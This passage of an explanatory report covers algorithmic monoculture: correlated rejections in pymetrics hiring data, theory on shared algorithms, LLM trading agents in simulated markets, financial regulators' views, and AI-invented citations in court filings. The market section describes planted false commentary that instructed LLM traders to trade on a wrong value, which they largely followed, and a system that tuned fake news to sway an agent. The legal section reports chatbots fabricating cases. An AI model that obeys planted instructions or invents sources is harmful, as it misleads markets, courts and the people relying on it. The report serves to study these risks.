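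The more common link was shared gameplay data. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days, so different models judged a person on the same session. If someone played badly because of a headache, that result would count in every application they made to a pymetrics client during that period.

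### Applicants whom every position rejected

Most people (84%) made only one application through pymetrics, but more than 500,000 made several. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten.

To judge whether this is a lot, Bommasani and colleagues calculate how often all of an applicant's positions would reject them if the rejections were independent. If every position rejected half its applicants, this would happen about 6% of the time for four positions (1/2⁴) and 0.1% for ten (1/2¹⁰). The study instead uses each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed figures exceeded the resulting baseline for every number of applications.

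The 4% figure comes from only 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, so about 21 of them got no recommendation. The study also counts positions rather than employers, so some of an applicant's ten positions may have been at the same company.

The models always give the same score for the same gameplay, so the researchers could test whether these people could have avoided rejection by applying elsewhere. They drew 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics score them with 495 models. The scoring worked for 939 applicants, each of whom got at least 52 recommendations.

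That is only partly reassuring, because people don't typically apply for 495 jobs. If the least successful applicant picked ten of the models at random, they would have about a one in three chance of failing all ten. With 25 models, the chance of failing them all would be about 6%.

For a more realistic test, the researchers limited each person to models that shared an applicant with those the person had actually faced. This left an average of 145 models per person, from which the researchers drew at random. The share of people with no recommendation fell below 0.1% only after 25 applications each, whereas 10 would have been enough if the models' decisions were independent.

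The study also looked at race. US regulators may investigate when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most-selected group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Pymetrics passed this test across all applications combined, with selection rates of 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for White applicants. When positions were tested separately, 10.6% failed for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. This result does not depend on an assumption of independence, but it concerns bias within single positions and does not show that the same individuals are screened out everywhere.

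### Shared errors or real differences between applicants

Rejections can cluster even when employers share nothing. One reason is that people who find a job stop applying, so people who kept getting rejected are overrepresented among those who reach ten applications. Rejections also clustered in the simulation, where this effect can't occur because the researchers set how many models scored each person.

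A harder problem is that applicants differ. Suppose half of them face a 30% chance of rejection at any position and the other half face 70%, and employers decide independently. The average rejection rate is 50%, but 1.4% of people would be rejected ten times in a row, about fourteen times the 0.1% expected under the baseline. This is the Eckhardt–Lee result applied to people instead of inputs. Some of these differences could be real differences in suitability, in which case the models would agree because their decisions were correct.

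Bommasani and colleagues defend their baseline by applying it to the largest earlier study of first-round screening, in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The companies used a mix of human and algorithmic screening, probably with little overlap in vendors. The baseline fitted well, with no significant difference overall between predicted and observed rates (p = 0.69). It predicted that 33% of applicants with four applications would hear from nobody, and the observed figure was 29%.

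The comparison can't show whether real people's rejections cluster at companies with separate screening, because the economists wrote the résumés to be equally appealing. This removed most of the differences between applicants that would make real rejections cluster. The résumés did vary in details such as names that suggest a race, but we'd expect results for near-equal applicants to fit the baseline well either way. The two data sets also cover different jobs. The fictitious applicants sought only entry-level jobs in the US, while pymetrics' applicants sought jobs up to director level around the world.

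Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* how much the choice of baseline can matter. They reanalysed the two exam leaderboards on which Kim and colleagues had found that language models share wrong answers. Once the baseline allowed for some questions being harder than others, the excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

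The earlier finding may still be right, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them vanished, because a question that all of those models missed counted as hard. The correlation returned as they added other companies' models. They conclude that their data can't show whether the models on one of the leaderboards are independent or so alike that the method fails to detect their similarity.

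The pymetrics records pose the same problem. A researcher could use the models' scores to estimate how hard each applicant is to place, but "hard to place" might then mean only that the person's game results understate their ability. Separating the two would require an outside measure, such as other vendors' decisions on the same people. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of applicants' quality or of how well the models pick good workers. Their study establishes that rejections from one vendor's models cluster, but not how much of the clustering comes from shared error.

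### What happens when developers share data or models

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of sharing, because the researcher decides what the models have in common. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested two kinds of sharing. Their measure divides the share of people whom every model fails by the share expected from independence:

H = P(all k models fail the same person) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k),

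where f₁ to f_k are the failure rates of the individual models. A value of 1 means no excess, and higher values mean that failures fall on the same people.

To test the effect of sharing training data, the researchers trained simple models to predict facts such as a person's credit risk or whether someone has health insurance. In one condition, all the models learned from the same records, and in the other, each learned from different records drawn from the same source. Models trained on the same records were generally wrong about the same people more often, though with exceptions. Error rates in the two conditions were nearly identical, so testing each model's accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

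Sharing a foundation model, a large pretrained model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects. The researchers built models to detect earrings and necklaces in photos of celebrities, starting some from CLIP, a foundation model for images, and training others from scratch. The models trained from scratch had the most failures in common. The researchers suggest that these models learned quirks of the celebrity photos, while CLIP's much broader training data kept the others from doing so.

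Fitting a simple classifier on top of an unchanged foundation model produced more shared failures than retraining the whole model, for both images and text. The experiments used models that are small by today's standards and tested classification rather than open-ended writing. Still, they are evidence against the assumption that services built on one foundation model must fail together more than services built separately.

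A follow-up by Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied commercial systems from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), the university's own account of the work, the study covered nine models for text, images and speech, with 1.7 million data points. In every setting, the models all failed or all succeeded more often than the baseline predicted. When one model improved, the gains went mostly to people whom other models already classified correctly.

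That study also compared models with humans in a way that avoids the weakness of the fictitious résumés. Three models and two dermatologists judged the same 656 images of skin lesions. The models' results coincided more than the baseline predicted on darker skin and slightly less on lighter skin. The dermatologists' results showed no such difference. If the images of darker skin were harder for everyone, the dermatologists' results should have shown it too, although two doctors are a small sample. The researchers could not identify the cause because the companies do not disclose their training data.

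### Why a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can be more accurate for each firm and still lower the total value of the people the firms hire. But correlated errors among employers don't necessarily leave anyone worse off, because a shared algorithm may be so much better than the alternatives that everyone gains.

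A small example with invented numbers shows how. Two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10 (Ann), 5 (Bob) and 0 (Cal). The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A good ranking is Ann, Bob, Cal, and a flawed one is Bob, Cal, Ann. If the firms share an algorithm, it produces the flawed ranking 10% of the time. If each firm instead uses its own human evaluator, each evaluator produces the flawed ranking 30% of the time, independently of the other.

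If both firms use the algorithm, both miss Ann whenever the algorithm does, which is 10% of the time. If each uses its own evaluator, both miss her only when both evaluators do, which is 30% × 30% = 9% of the time. The table gives the average value of each firm's hire.

| | Firm 2 uses the algorithm | Firm 2 uses its evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses the algorithm** | 7.00 each | Firm 1: 7.85, Firm 2: 6.85 |
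| **Firm 1 uses its evaluator** | Firm 1: 6.85, Firm 2: 7.85 | 7.05 each |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it and get 7.00 each, although they would have had 7.05 each if neither had adopted it. The total is highest, at 14.70, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its evaluator.

The general theorem holds under two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either must still be better on average than its second choice. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, since a weaker competitor leaves better candidates behind. Then, for any accuracy of the human evaluators, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt even though doing so leaves them jointly worse off.

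The proof starts with a firm whose rival uses the algorithm. The firm prefers its own independent evaluator if the algorithm is only as accurate as the evaluators, and prefers the algorithm if it is nearly perfect. At some accuracy in between, the firm does equally well with either. By the second condition, it would do better if both firms used evaluators. So at that accuracy, and slightly above it, both firms would be better off without the algorithm.

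In the example, sharing the algorithm does harm only if it overlooks Ann between 9% and 12.5% of the time. If it overlooks her less often, sharing it beats using two evaluators, and if it overlooks her more often, one firm gains by going back to its evaluator. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small. In one case with two firms the loss is about 4%, and with three firms the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing has no effect.

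### How large the loss can be

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that the loss is at most half of the best achievable total value of hires. The bound holds when firms choose freely among any number of shared and private rankings and no firm can gain by switching. (The Kleinberg who co-wrote the 2021 theorem is Jon Kleinberg.)

To see why, take the people the firms would hire under the best possible arrangement. Under the actual one, earlier firms may already have taken some of them. If those people account for at least half the value, the actual hires include them and are worth at least half the optimum. Otherwise, more than half the value is still available when each firm's turn comes, and firms could get at least that much by switching to the rankings they use in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, their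 actual hires must already be worth at least as much.

The bound is tight, because Kleinberg and colleagues construct cases where the loss comes arbitrarily close to half. It also depends on a condition they call stochastic consistency: for any two candidates and any two places in the ranking, the better candidate must be at least as likely to get the higher place, with everyone else's position fixed. (The example with Ann breaks this condition, but its loss is only about 5% of the best total.) Systematic bias can break it too. If the wrong order is up to 1/(1−δ) times as likely as the right one, the ceiling on the ratio between best and actual totals rises from 2 to

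1 + 1/(1−δ)².

For δ = 0.2, that is about 2.6. With no limit on the bias, the ratio can grow in proportion to the number of firms. Kleinberg and colleagues find the factor of two reassuring, but it is a worst case for the firms' total and does not show which applicants lose out.

### Whether a shared algorithm leaves more people without work

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the usual complaint about exclusion fails. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 theorem.) If the number of jobs is fixed, as in the simulated job market, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. Firms that share a ranking can't all hire the person at the top, so the runner-up gets the next job. Separate algorithms can still leave someone without a job, because every firm may rank that person second and hire a different first choice.

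Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about groups. A single algorithm is more likely to be biased against a given group than 90 algorithms are to all share that bias. But separate algorithms can leave a whole group without jobs even when none of them ranks that group's members last. Which system is riskier depends on how the algorithms are biased, and they don't think any one assumption about that is obviously more realistic.

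The argument about the number of jobs is sound, and it limits what we can conclude from the pymetrics figures. The 4% of applicants who were rejected for every position they applied for did not add 4% to unemployment, because other people presumably got those jobs. But the runner-up argument fits pymetrics poorly. Its models compare each score with a fixed threshold, and an average position had about 1,400 recommended applicants, so an employer would rarely run out of them and turn to applicants below the threshold.

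The remaining worry is that the same people are rejected every time. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm responds to things that change, such as new credentials and recent performance. They call a system that scores people once, on features they cannot change, a caricature. Pymetrics came closer to that caricature than they allow, since an applicant who got a new qualification in March was still scored for the next employer on gameplay from January. However, its models weighed the gameplay differently for each client, and people could play again after 330 days.

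Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously the objection that a shared algorithm may stop learning. Suppose people repeatedly choose between two options and always pick the one with the better record so far. If the better option starts with a run of bad luck, everyone who sees that record abandons it and never discovers the mistake. Groups with separate records are less likely to all make the same mistake, and Hedden and Raghavan prove that such groups identify the better option more often over a long enough period. In their hiring simulations, separate algorithms also learned more than a single algorithm of similar quality.

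Pooling the information from all the algorithms into one shared algorithm removed this disadvantage and led to better hires than keeping them separate. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is always practical, because someone would still have to collect every firm's independent judgements. Pymetrics, for example, trained its models on a client's current employees, and people whom the models rejected seldom got the chance to show that they could do the job well.

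These defences depend largely on the number of jobs being fixed, which makes one applicant's loss another's gain. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. The number of correct diagnoses is not fixed, so when every model misreads the same patient's scan, no other patient benefits.

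## Trading agents that share a mistaken belief

Traders who share a model can move the price at which everyone trades, including people who have never used it, whereas a screening model shared by employers may mainly affect who gets a job. Ross and colleagues had language models trade in a simulated market to test whether sharing a model makes markets less stable. Models that traded alike moved the price closer to its true value when their information was accurate, and away from it when they all received the same false information.

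### Splitting a trade into a correction and a remainder

The researchers set the true value of the simulated asset, so they can measure how wrong its price is. The gap G is the true value minus the current price. A trader who buys when the gap is positive and sells when it is negative pushes the price towards the truth. To measure how strongly a model does this, Ross and colleagues fit a straight line to its orders:

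a = λG + r.

Here a is the size of the order (negative for a sale), and λ is the slope of the line. The term λG is the part of the trade that corrects the price. The remainder r is the actual order minus the one the line predicts.

Suppose the asset is worth $120, the price is $100 and λ is 1.5. The line predicts a purchase of 30 shares. If the model buys 22, the remainder is −8. Buying fewer shares than predicted need not be a mistake, because the model may be short of cash or reacting sensibly to a recent trend.

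The price moves with the average order, so remainders that traders share do not cancel, and this creates the risk floor in a market. If every trader buys eight shares fewer than the line predicts for a while, orders reach zero when 1.5G equals 8. The price then settles $5.33 below the true value, whether there are ten traders or ten thousand.

### Seven models in 64 scenarios

In the first experiment, seven models each traded in 64 scenarios with different gaps, price trends, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers averaged each model's five answers per scenario, fitted a line to those averages, and correlated the residuals for all 21 pairs.

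More capable pairs had more strongly correlated remainders, whether the researchers measured capability with the MMLU-Pro exam or with users' votes in Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more companies does not address the main cause of the correlation.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one erratic model would lower six correlations at once, and a regression that treats the pairs as independent overstates how certain the result is. The finding about providers has even less support, because only three pairs shared a provider. The paper's table lists eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and any seven of them would include exactly three such pairs.

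The correlation may also have a harmless explanation. The line accounts only for the gap, so if two models both react sensibly to a price trend, their remainders will be correlated. Weaker models may also answer less consistently, and random variation between answers lowers a model's measured correlation with every other model, even if the models' underlying tendencies are the same.

A higher correlation also doesn't prove that better models raise the risk floor. The floor is the correlation multiplied by the variance of the remainder, and better models may have smaller remainders. If the correlation rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while the variance halves from 0.02 to 0.01, the floor falls from 0.008 to 0.006. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that capability can affect both quantities, but they report a single floor for all the models together, the 0.010 mentioned earlier, compared with a variance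 of 0.021 for one model.

### Markets with accurate information

The second experiment put models into a market for 100 rounds. The asset's true value began at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. Some traders were copies of one language model, and the rest were "noise traders" that bought and sold at random. Each round, the models received the price, its recent history, the amount of cash and shares they held, and an imprecise signal of the true value.

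The price stayed closer to the true value as the share of language models in the market rose. This held for all three models tested, even though every market used copies of a single model, the most extreme monoculture possible. Models that traded more aggressively on the gap between price and true value left smaller pricing errors.

| | Shares ordered per dollar of gap | Remaining price error, accurate information | Orders in the right direction, false commentary |
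|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite (Flash in the last column) | 1.51 | 1.33 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 | 42% |

The test was easy because a signal gave the models the asset's approximate value, and they only had to beat traders who knew nothing. The researchers ran each condition five times. The models are also well behind the best of late 2026, and three models are too few to show how capability affects a market.

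### Markets with false commentary

In the third experiment, Ross and colleagues also showed every model eight pieces of market commentary in every round. In one version the commentary was generic and mixed, and the models still kept the price closer to the true value than noise traders did. In the other, all eight pieces said that the value signal was 25–30% too high.

With the false commentary, pricing errors were larger when more of the traders were language models. When models made up the whole market, the error was five to seven times as large as in a market with only noise traders. The last column of the table shows how often the models' orders moved the price towards the true value. With the mixed commentary, the figure was 100% for all three models.

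The false commentary also instructed the models to trade on the lower estimate, so part of the effect may be obedience. By a rough calculation, traders who believed the asset was worth 25–30% less than its true value would push the price about 26 to 31 points too low on average. A price that stayed at 100 would be wrong by about 10 points on average, and random trading would tend to make that error larger, so following the commentary exactly would produce at most about three times the baseline error. Something else must have pushed the price further, perhaps models that kept selling below the level the commentary implied.

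The researchers did not run a version that made the same false claim without the instruction, which would have separated belief from obedience. They also ran each condition only three times. Other research suggests that agents do not always act on false news. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes a system that wrote fake financial news and refined it according to an agent's reactions. Of the fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision, but only 26.7% changed the trade. The agent in that test did not face eight voices that all agreed.

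### Shared news and shared models

The false commentary reached every trader, so the experiment cannot show whether the damage came from using the same model or from reading the same news. Ross and colleagues separate these possibilities in theory. They divide the variance of the remainder into a part that models of one family share (A), a part that all traders share because of their common situation (P), and a part unique to each trader (U). The correlation between two traders' remainders is then

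(A + P) / (A + P + U) for models of the same family, and

P / (A + P + U) for models of different families.

If A = 3, P = 2 and U = 5, two traders from the same family have a correlation of 0.5 and two from different families have a correlation of 0.2, so mixing families helps a great deal. If a false story then reaches everyone and raises P to 20, the correlations rise to 0.82 and 0.71, and mixing families hardly helps.

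The third experiment raised P. It shows what happens when credulous traders all receive the same falsehood. People who believed the commentary would have moved the price in the same direction. To show that language models make this worse, an experiment would need to give the same commentary to human professionals, or to markets that mix several model families.

Some of the shared behaviour also comes from the simulation's design. Unlike real funds, which hold different portfolios, the models all started with the same one, so they ran out of cash or shares at similar moments. Ross and colleagues identify this as the main source of P in their simulated market.

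### Whether models follow the crowd

Traders can also converge by copying one another, which economists call herding. In a typical herding experiment, each participant gets a private hint about an asset's value and sees what earlier participants did. An information cascade begins when people ignore their own hints and copy earlier participants.

Language models seem less prone to cascades than people. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that Hansen and Lee used language models to repeat an experiment first run on finance professionals. The models followed their own hint 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Cascades appeared in 0–9% of the models' decisions and in roughly 20% of the professionals'.

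This is consistent with the correlations that Ross and colleagues measured. A model that relies on its own information is safer when traders have different information, because it does not copy another trader's mistake. But when every trader receives the same news, models can make the same trade without observing one another.

Forecasting models can be very similar in this way. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a study in which ten language models forecasting in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The formula used earlier for judge models gives an average correlation of about 0.68.

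### What US fund holdings show

Evidence from real portfolios is harder to interpret. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) analyses the quarterly reports in which US investment managers list their holdings. It concludes that AI makes the market's worst losses 18–54% larger, but only part of the argument for this figure comes from data.

Meng and Chen found that the portfolios of managers with at least $500 million became slightly more alike. Their average cosine similarity, which is 0 for portfolios with nothing in common and 1 for portfolios with identical proportions, rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 between late 2016 and 2022. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%.

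Funds' portfolios can become more similar without anyone changing strategy. Suppose two funds each hold ten stocks in equal amounts and have one in common, giving them a similarity of 0.1. If the shared stock doubles in price and nobody trades, their similarity rises to 0.31. Large technology companies, which many funds held, grew enormously in this period. Meng and Chen report checks that exclude the largest companies and control for index funds, but they describe their causal evidence as suggestive rather than definitive.

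Their causal test uses a manager's "technology receptivity" before AI spread, measured as the share of the manager's portfolio in the 50 most widely held stocks. Managers who already owned popular stocks might well have come to resemble one another without AI. The comparison also ends in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT appeared, so it concerns earlier forms of machine learning.

The 18–54% comes from a model of the market. It multiplies losses by

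M = 1 / (1 − φρβ/λ′),

where φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ is the correlation between their signals, and β is the strength of feedback from prices to real values. Feedback occurs, for example, when a falling share price makes it more expensive for a company to borrow. The last term, λ′, is how far an order moves the price.

Meng and Chen estimate φ at 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28. They put the fraction φρβ/λ′ between 0.15 and 0.35, which gives values of M from 1.18 to 1.54. But they infer φ from the growing similarity of portfolios, which AI adoption is supposed to explain. They also acknowledge that β is the least certain estimate, because their method cannot distinguish between feedback and investors gradually learning what a company is worth.

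The result depends heavily on β. If the true value were half the paper's estimate, losses would increase by about 8–21%. If β were zero, correlated signals would still make prices more volatile, but M would be 1, meaning no amplification. The paper's minute-by-minute figures for crashes also come from the model, because the study had no trading data at that frequency. The 18–54% increase is therefore a conditional prediction, and nobody has observed losses of that size caused by AI.

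### What financial regulators have said

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) explains how AI could lead firms to hold similar positions. They might use the same few models or data sets, or build separate models with very similar designs. In a crisis, they could all sell the same assets at once. Firms that trade with borrowed money might have to sell more as prices fell.

Lending could go wrong in a similar way if many banks relied on a component with the same hidden flaw. They could all misjudge the same risks, as lenders did before the 2008 crisis. The Bank of England also says AI could make markets safer. Firms might manage their risks better, and investment managers might offer more customised portfolios, which would reduce correlation. The Bank credits the point about portfolios to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally.

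According to Meng and Chen, the European Central Bank, the FSB and the International Monetary Fund had each identified AI-driven convergence as an emerging risk by 2024. In December 2025, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole, published a report on AI. Ross and colleagues cite its concern that similar models could make institutions' behaviour more uniform and harder to supervise. The ESRB's *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025) says the report calls for a "thoughtful and measured" policy approach, possibly including changes to the rules meant to keep financial firms sound.

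Regulators treat correlated trading by AI agents as a possibility they still need to study. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a parliamentary committee in April 2026 that the evidence suggested firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk (Breeden 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). She added that the risks were likely to grow, perhaps rapidly. The Bank was working with foreign counterparts on simulations to learn when trading agents might herd, and the FSB was working on sound practices for using AI.

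The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) took a more urgent tone in November, saying that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, individually and in groups, and that common technologies and providers are deepening the connections between financial institutions. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee also examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information and warned of greater volatility.

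These regulators also warn about cyberattacks and the share prices of AI companies, but those warnings are not evidence of correlated trading. According to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System*, the ESRB and the Bank of England published reports in July 2026 on the threat that advanced models pose to financial firms' cyber defences. Breeden discusses share prices separately from the use of AI in finance. A crash in AI companies' shares could hurt those companies' lenders even if no bank used a language model.

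### How much financial firms leave to language models

Most financial firms use AI, much of it for routine work. techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 75% of firms in an official UK survey used AI. Foundation models, which include language models, accounted for 17% of uses. Outside suppliers provided the AI for a third of uses, up from 17% in 2022, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. The figures are two years old and probably understate current use.

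The most common purpose was improving internal processes, with 72% of firms using AI for this or planning to, followed by fraud detection (64%) and customer support (62%). In April 2025, the Bank of England said the use of AI in credit risk management was still at an early stage overall. Trading firms already used older techniques such as decision trees, but autonomous AI trading did not appear to be widespread.

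Ren and colleagues report that language-model agents now read market data, decide how much to buy and place orders, and that some do so with real money. An industry survey cited by Meng and Chen found that about 91% of hedge funds used or planned to use AI tools. Neither finding shows how much money language models trade without human approval.

*The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) demonstrates what a more autonomous system could look like. In it, 44 agents estimate returns for 18 types of asset, build portfolios by 21 methods, criticise one another's proposals and vote, all within the limits of an investment policy that people write. The paper is not evidence that banks work this way. Two of its authors run the company Altbridge, and the third co-founded it.

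The design also shows how a mistaken belief could spread inside one firm. A single agent first decides whether the economy is, for example, expanding or in recession, and all the agents that estimate returns use its answer. A later agent builds a portfolio as different as possible from the others, but it starts from the same estimated returns, so it would not correct a wrong view of the economy.

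In April 2026, US regulators replaced their long-standing guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. According to Ren and colleagues, the new version leaves out generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly.

### Whether shared models have caused a market event

None of the market shocks that these researchers and regulators cite as warnings has a demonstrated link to shared language models. Ross and colleagues point to the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value, long before today's language models existed. Meng and Chen cite the 12.4% fall in Japan's Nikkei index in August 2024 and a 67% jump in the shares of the taxi-app company Lyft after a typing error. They present both as examples of algorithms reacting alike, but don't show that language models were involved.

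In a more recent case, hedge funds following similar strategies with borrowed money contributed to a rise in French government bond yields when they reduced their positions, according to the Bank of England's November 2026 report. This resembles what people fear from trading agents that share a mistaken belief, but traders can evidently crowd into the same positions without a common language model. Anyone who blames a model for a similar event will first have to rule out borrowing and shared strategies.

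Research on trading agents offers little help in investigating such an event. Ren and colleagues found that almost none of it covers audits or reviews after an incident. No study they reviewed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

This makes it hard to trace a market event back to a model. Existing records show what an agent ordered and when, but the agent's explanation may misstate why it acted, and the supplier may have updated the model since. Ren and colleagues cite a test of methods for finding the cause when groups of agents fail at a task. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases, but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

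## Invented citations in court filings

A false citation in a court filing leaves clearer evidence than a bad trade, which is hard to trace back to a language model. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited decision exists. If it doesn't, the judge may demand an explanation and describe the episode in a published ruling.

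### From Mata v. Avianca to 2,334 cases

The first such case to become widely known was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. The passenger's lawyers had cited decisions that ChatGPT invented, and in June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined them $5,000. They also had to notify every judge they had named as the author of an invented opinion, according to TrustCitation, which sells citation checks. The programmer Simon Willison suspected at the time that the story would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, but Willison (2025) called that assumption naive.

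Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting court decisions about AI fabrications in a database in April 2025. Using this database, Langham (2026) counts 11 US cases in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 by late July. Worldwide, the database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

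Invented citations have come from lawyers, including prosecutors, and from people representing themselves. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) says they were most often using chatbots. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court publicly reprimanded a former federal prosecutor who had drafted a brief with AI and filed it with fabricated quotations. In England, a senior prosecutor cited an imaginary case in the High Court. The Guardian, quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understood that the case came from an AI answer shown during an internet search, so people can pick up a hallucination without opening a chatbot.

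### Why the count is not a rate

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. A false citation therefore enters the database only if somebody notices it, a court writes about it and Charlotin learns of the decision. Nobody knows how many false citations go unnoticed, or how many filings prepared with AI contain nothing invented.

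The count also depends on which court records Charlotin can search. Vaquill (2026) found that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed in mid-October came from the United States. US court records are easier to search, so this doesn't show that American lawyers are more careless.

New cases appear to have declined during 2026. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

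Some of the decline may reflect delays in adding cases to the database. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but the database held only about 712 at the end of 2025. Charlotin has apparently added more than 200 older decisions since then, so the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too. But at its current pace the fourth quarter would end at about 200 cases, less than half the first quarter's total, and it would take a very large number of late additions to close that gap.

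Counts also depend on what the compiler includes. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems (Bot Mutiny, *England and Wales Courts*, 2026). A UK tracker that includes suspected cases had reached 100 a month earlier (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

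Sometimes nobody can establish that AI produced a fictitious citation. In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a brief. The brief's author denied using generative AI to write the section that cited them, and the court did not determine where they came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a different tracker nevertheless listed the case as an AI incident.

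To measure the rate of invented citations, researchers would have to check every citation in a representative sample of filings, whether or not anyone had complained. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) describes a similar audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. It conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 hallucinated citations. Most of these would not appear in a list of publicly exposed authors.

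### A judge's order with an invented precedent

In the most serious cases, invented material gets past the judge and into a court order. On 20 July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public court records. In a letter that October, Wingate (2025) explained that drafts normally went through several reviews, including a check with citation software, but that this early draft was entered in the public record by mistake without them.

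*Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and quoted four phrases that do not appear in the law. The order also relied on statements from four people who do not appear in the record and may not exist. It cited a nonexistent case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, which FindLaw says it presented as a 1974 appeals court decision.

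The state's lawyers reported errors two days later. They knew who had sued the state and what its law said, so they could easily spot the wrong names and quotations. The court then replaced the order with a corrected version backdated to 20 July, but this version still cited *Cousins*. The news site Mississippi Today soon reported that the ruling cited cases that didn't appear to exist, in an article reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025). A search of a legal database would have revealed the problem.

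The state asked Wingate to restore the original order to the public record. He refused on 1 August, attributing the problems to clerical errors and writing that "No further explanation is warranted", according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. In October, Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed the errors in a letter to the judge (Grassley, 2025). Wingate disclosed in his reply that the clerk had used Perplexity.

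Wingate maintained that the mistakes did not affect the core legal reasoning. On appeal, Judge Jerry Smith asked whether anyone could be confident that the invented material "didn't infect his ultimate reasoning" (Legaltech Monitor, 2026). On 22 October 2026 the appeals court cancelled a later order by Wingate that had kept the law blocked, and it sent the case to a different judge. The state can enforce the law again while the case continues.

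The inventions were one reason for this outcome, but the appeals court also criticised what it considered misreadings of Supreme Court precedent, according to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026). The court did not decide whether the law was constitutional, and it did not sanction Wingate.

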